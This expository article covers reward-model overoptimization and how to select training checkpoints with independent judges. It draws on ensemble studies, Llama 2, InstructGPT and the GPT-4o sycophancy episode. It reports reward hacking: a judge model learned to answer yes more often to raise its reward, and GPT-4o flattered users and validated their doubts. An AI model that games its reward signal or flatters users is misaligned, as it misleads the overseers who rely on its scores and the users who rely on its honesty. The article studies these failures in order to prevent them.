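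A fixed limit on KL divergence only partly solves the problem. Language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, so a limit found with human labels in one run might suit a similar run. But it would not suit a different method, since reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores.

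The gold model was a learned model with the same architecture as its proxies, and it labeled pairs without the inconsistency of human raters. These effects may therefore differ in size with human raters.

#### How often quality falls

Quality does not have to fall as optimization increases. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out when it does for best-of-n. Rank all the responses a model might write to a prompt by proxy score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true quality at each rank. Then

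expected quality of the selected response = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du

As n grows, the weight n × u^(n−1) shifts toward the top ranks. With n = 64, 47% of it falls on the top 1% of responses. A reward model's average accuracy is weak evidence about that top 1%. Quality can decline as n grows only if Q decreases near the top ranks.

Whether the highest-scoring of n responses keeps getting better as n grows depends on the reward model's largest errors. It does if the errors are normally distributed and independent of quality. If very large errors are more common, as in the heavy-tailed distributions that the researchers studied, an extreme score reflects the error more than the response's quality, and the quality of the selected response eventually falls back to that of a random one. It can fall below random if the errors vary most on the worst responses.

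The researchers checked this on public sets of 32 responses per prompt, written by four models for five tasks with checkable answers. Declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. Modest best-of-n sampling therefore often does no harm, at least on tasks like these. None of the tasks tested safety, so the result does not extend to it. The result also does not cover larger n, or reinforcement learning, which can move a model much further from where it started.

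### Ensembles and the errors they share

One defense is to train several reward models and combine their scores, so that fooling one of them is not enough. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this in a setup like Gao's. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds, and in some tests they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for variance. Only the last two rules reject a response that a single model badly overrates:

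| | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Response B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1 | −1.5 |

The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization with best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, while the mean did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to eliminate it, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

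These results are encouraging, but the labels were reversed at random. The members of an ensemble can instead all learn the same consistent bias, such as scoring longer answers higher. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembling does not remove errors that all members share.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why such errors are hard to detect. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a part c that all the judges share and an independent part u of its own. For J judges,

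variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores for one response. If Var(c) and Var(u) are both 0.5, five judges have an error variance of 0.6 and a disagreement of 0.4. If Var(c) rose to 2, the error variance would rise to 2.1, but the disagreement would still be 0.4. A penalty for disagreement therefore does nothing about shared errors.

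No analysis of the judges' scores alone can detect an error that all the judges share. If every judge gives a response a 7, the response may deserve a 7, or it may deserve a 5 and every judge may have scored it 2 points too high. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as human labels or an exact test of correctness. Using one stronger judge as that evidence is risky because its own random errors look exactly like errors shared by the rest of the panel.

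In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, a panel of four judges was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. In another, where judges chose among 32 answers to each school mathematics question, averaging five judges' scores instead of using one judge's raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Averaging also clearly reduced how much the scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers. None of five other ways of using the scores, including taking the lowest, clearly chose better answers than averaging. The model writing the answers was very weak, and only 41% of the test questions had any correct answer to choose, so stronger models may give different results.

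### Reward models as selectors at OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI chose between versions of InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, partly by reward score. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company first trained models to imitate human demonstrations, making 16 passes through the data, and then selected the final model from this stage by its reward-model score on validation prompts. Validation loss, the usual criterion, was best after one pass, but longer training improved both reward scores and human ratings, so reward score was the better criterion.

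This success is weaker support for reusing a training signal than it may seem, because the imitation-trained models had learned from demonstrations, not from reward scores. Their training therefore couldn't have taught them to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. That became possible in the next stage, when OpenAI used PPO to optimize the model against the reward model, with a KL penalty to limit overoptimization.

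OpenAI applied the same selection rule to two rival models that it had trained on public datasets. It also used reward scores to choose the introductory text that helped the older GPT-3 follow instructions. For the main comparisons, it relied on human raters and on prompts from customers whose data it had not used in training. Raters who had supplied no training data gave the models similar rankings to those from raters who had.

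*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes five rounds of training with human feedback. In each round, Meta compared several experimental versions using scores from its latest reward models, which also supplied the training signal. Meta did this to save time and money, and later had people evaluate the major versions.

Meta took several precautions:

- Three annotators rated responses to a set of test prompts on a seven-point scale, and the reward scores tracked their ratings well overall.
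- A second, more general reward model, trained on public datasets, scored the new versions too. Meta saw no divergence between its scores and those of the main reward models, and suggested that regularly updating the main ones might have prevented it.
- When collecting the next round of human comparisons, Meta sampled responses from both the new and the previous model, which would reveal a step backward.

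The size of Llama 2's lead over ChatGPT still depended on the judge. From the third round on, Meta's reward models scored Llama 2 higher on both helpfulness and safety. GPT-4 preferred the final version in more than 60% of comparisons, a smaller margin than the reward models gave. With human raters, the largest model (70 billion parameters) won 36% of comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Its win rate excluding ties was about 53%.

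These figures are consistent with Llama 2's advantage shrinking as the judge becomes more independent of its training, but they do not prove it, because the prompts differed. The automated judges scored responses to 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts, while the human raters judged responses to about 4,000 helpfulness prompts. Some of the difference between 60% and 53% could come from the prompts.

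Meta reported that its safety reward model caught 55% of the unsafe responses in its test set at the cutoff used to filter unsafe responses during training. If the same cutoff were also used to choose which version of the trained model to keep, a version that only shifted its unsafe responses toward the kinds the reward model misses would look safer. Touvron and colleagues do not report that this happened.

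### New test items and a narrow validation set

Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *PRAGREST* that they selected checkpoints with the same judge they used in training. They trained models to understand implied meanings, such as the complaint in "This town is a chimney." Each model's judge was its own original, untuned version, which compared the model's answers with reference answers. The training reward depended mainly on the judge's verdict. The researchers saved a checkpoint after every training step, had the same judge score each one on 600 newly generated questions, and kept the one that scored highest.

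Because the questions were new, a checkpoint could not be selected for memorizing its training examples. The judge's own errors could still affect the selection, and the judge matched a human consensus on only 80 of 100 answers. Having a reference answer probably reduced this problem, because a model can't raise its score through style alone if the judge checks a short answer against a known one.

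On the three outside benchmarks that measure accuracy, the selected models beat their starting points by an average of 5.4 points for Qwen3-8B and 5.5 for Qwen3-14B. These gains show that the training worked, but they don't show whether the judge picked the best checkpoint, since many of the others may also have beaten the starting point.

In *RECURSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of selecting checkpoints. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to judge responses against lists of criteria. A copy of the model, updated at every step, graded the judge's reasoning from 0 to 4, and those grades were the only reward.

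In one of their experiments, choosing between two runs by reward alone would have favored the run whose accuracy improved less. When the judge and the checker both answered yes or no, the average reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70 in about 90 training steps, but accuracy on human-verified labels improved by only 0.1 points. The model had learned to say yes more often. When the checker gave a numerical grade instead, the reward rose only from 0.48 to 0.66, but accuracy improved by 6.3 points.

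The main run used numerical grades. The researchers monitored it on 100 prompts with human-verified labels and later tested its checkpoints on four outside benchmarks.

| Measure | Start | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the validation set | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| RubricBench (choosing the better response) | 76.0% | 79.1% | 77.8% |
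| ProfBench (professional tasks) | 73.1% | 74.7% | 71.5% |
| CheckEval (correlation with ratings of summaries) | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |
| Checker's grades that were exactly right | 21.5% | 48.2% | 36.0% |

Validation accuracy was highest at step 180. That checkpoint scored an average of 5.41 points below the best checkpoint for each outside benchmark, hardly better than the last checkpoint, which averaged 5.51 points below.

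This failure occurred because the validation set covered only hard criteria in the same style as the training data. It did not come from reusing a training judge, since the validation labels were human-verified and had no part in the reward. An independent signal can therefore also mislead if it covers too little of what the developer cares about.

A better choice came from also tracking the quality of the training signal. Liu and colleagues combined the judge's accuracy A with the checker's average error e, expressed as a share of its scale:

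V = [A + 2(1 − e)] / 3

At step 130, A was 0.737 and e was about 0.26, giving a V of 0.74. By step 200, A had risen to 0.759, but e had also risen, to 0.33, and V had fallen to 0.70. Selecting by V picked step 130, which averaged only 1.20 points below the benchmarks' best results. Late in training, the checker had become too lenient and was giving mediocre reasoning high grades.

The evidence for this rule is still limited. In a second run, with a Gemma model, V and validation accuracy picked the same checkpoint. But developers can easily apply the general idea elsewhere by having people label a small, fixed number of responses from successive checkpoints and checking whether the training judge is becoming less accurate on them.

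### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Training and selection can miss the same problem even when the feedback comes from people. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its review.

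The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favor agreeable answers. The company did not isolate the effect of each change.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of behavior, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small share of users given the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy specifically. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update based on the testers' impressions alone, and it chose to release the update.

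The A/B test was much less independent of training than it looked. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the same kind of feedback had become a reward in training. If users rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will flatter more, and a test based on their ratings will show that as an improvement.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. It also promised to:

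- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- let problems such as deception, hallucination or a bad personality block a release, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- in some cases, let volunteers try a model before its general release

The testers' impressions were useful because they did not come from the ratings used to train the model. Impressions still shouldn't generally take priority over measurements, because testers will sometimes dislike harmless changes, and an account of one failure leaves out the times they were wrong. But a vague complaint from someone outside the training loop is a good reason to build a specific test before release.

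### The same judge or an independent one

Cost is a weak reason to reuse the training judge, although it is the one usually given. Scoring ten checkpoints on 1,000 prompts each takes 10,000 judgments, which would cost $10 at the tenth of a cent per comment that Hakimi and colleagues paid to use GPT-5.2. Long responses would cost more, but the total would usually be small compared with the cost of the training run.

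Consistency is a better argument for selecting checkpoints with the training judge. That judge reflects the developer's own policy or preferences, whereas an outside judge may select a checkpoint using rules the developer doesn't share. Giving the outside judge the developer's written policy reduces this problem, but a developer whose reward model was trained on human choices may have no written policy to give.

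The training judge is also useful early in a run, when the proxy and true scores tend to rise together. It can reveal a broken run or a checkpoint that needs more training. It is least useful for choosing among late checkpoints, where overoptimization is most likely.

In that situation, even an imprecise independent judge can be the better choice. Suppose an early checkpoint is truly 2 points better than a late one, but the late one has learned to exploit the training judge and gains 5 points on its score. The training judge then puts the late checkpoint ahead by 3 points. An independent judge that is unbiased but has a standard error of 2 points on the difference would rank the two correctly 84% of the time. Using more prompts would raise that percentage, but it would also make the training judge more likely to favor the wrong checkpoint.

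That example assumes a judge without the training judge's bias. A second judge can be more or less independent of the training setup, and what it can reveal depends on which parts of that setup it does not share.

| What differs from training | What it can expose | What can remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Only the prompts | Lucky results and memorized answers | Every consistent error of the training judge |
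| Random seed of the reward model | Quirks of one reward model | Biases in the preference data and the underlying model |
| Preference data and underlying model | Biases particular to one dataset or model family | Mistakes common to most learned judges |
| Kind of evidence, such as blind human labels or exact tests | Mistakes common to learned judges | The raters' own biases, and anything the test leaves out |

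PragREST's new questions belong in the first row, Coste's ensembles in the second and Llama 2's second reward model mostly in the third. The last row requires care because the human feedback may be the same kind used in training, as it was in GPT-4o's A/B test.

An independent judge can also stop being independent. If a developer uses the same judge to choose among versions in every round, and builds each round on the last winner, the surviving versions will increasingly be those that score well with that judge. Choosing once among eight checkpoints selects for high scores far less strongly than thousands of training updates do, but the effect accumulates over repeated rounds. A developer can guard against this by holding back one set of human labels or one test until the final choice.

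None of these cases used human evaluation to compare the checkpoint chosen by the training judge with the one chosen by an independent judge from the same set, so the size of the independent judge's advantage is unknown. A second judge is worth using even if that advantage is small, because scoring the same checkpoints with both judges takes little extra work. If the training judge's scores keep rising after the other judge's scores begin to fall, the developer knows which checkpoints people should examine.
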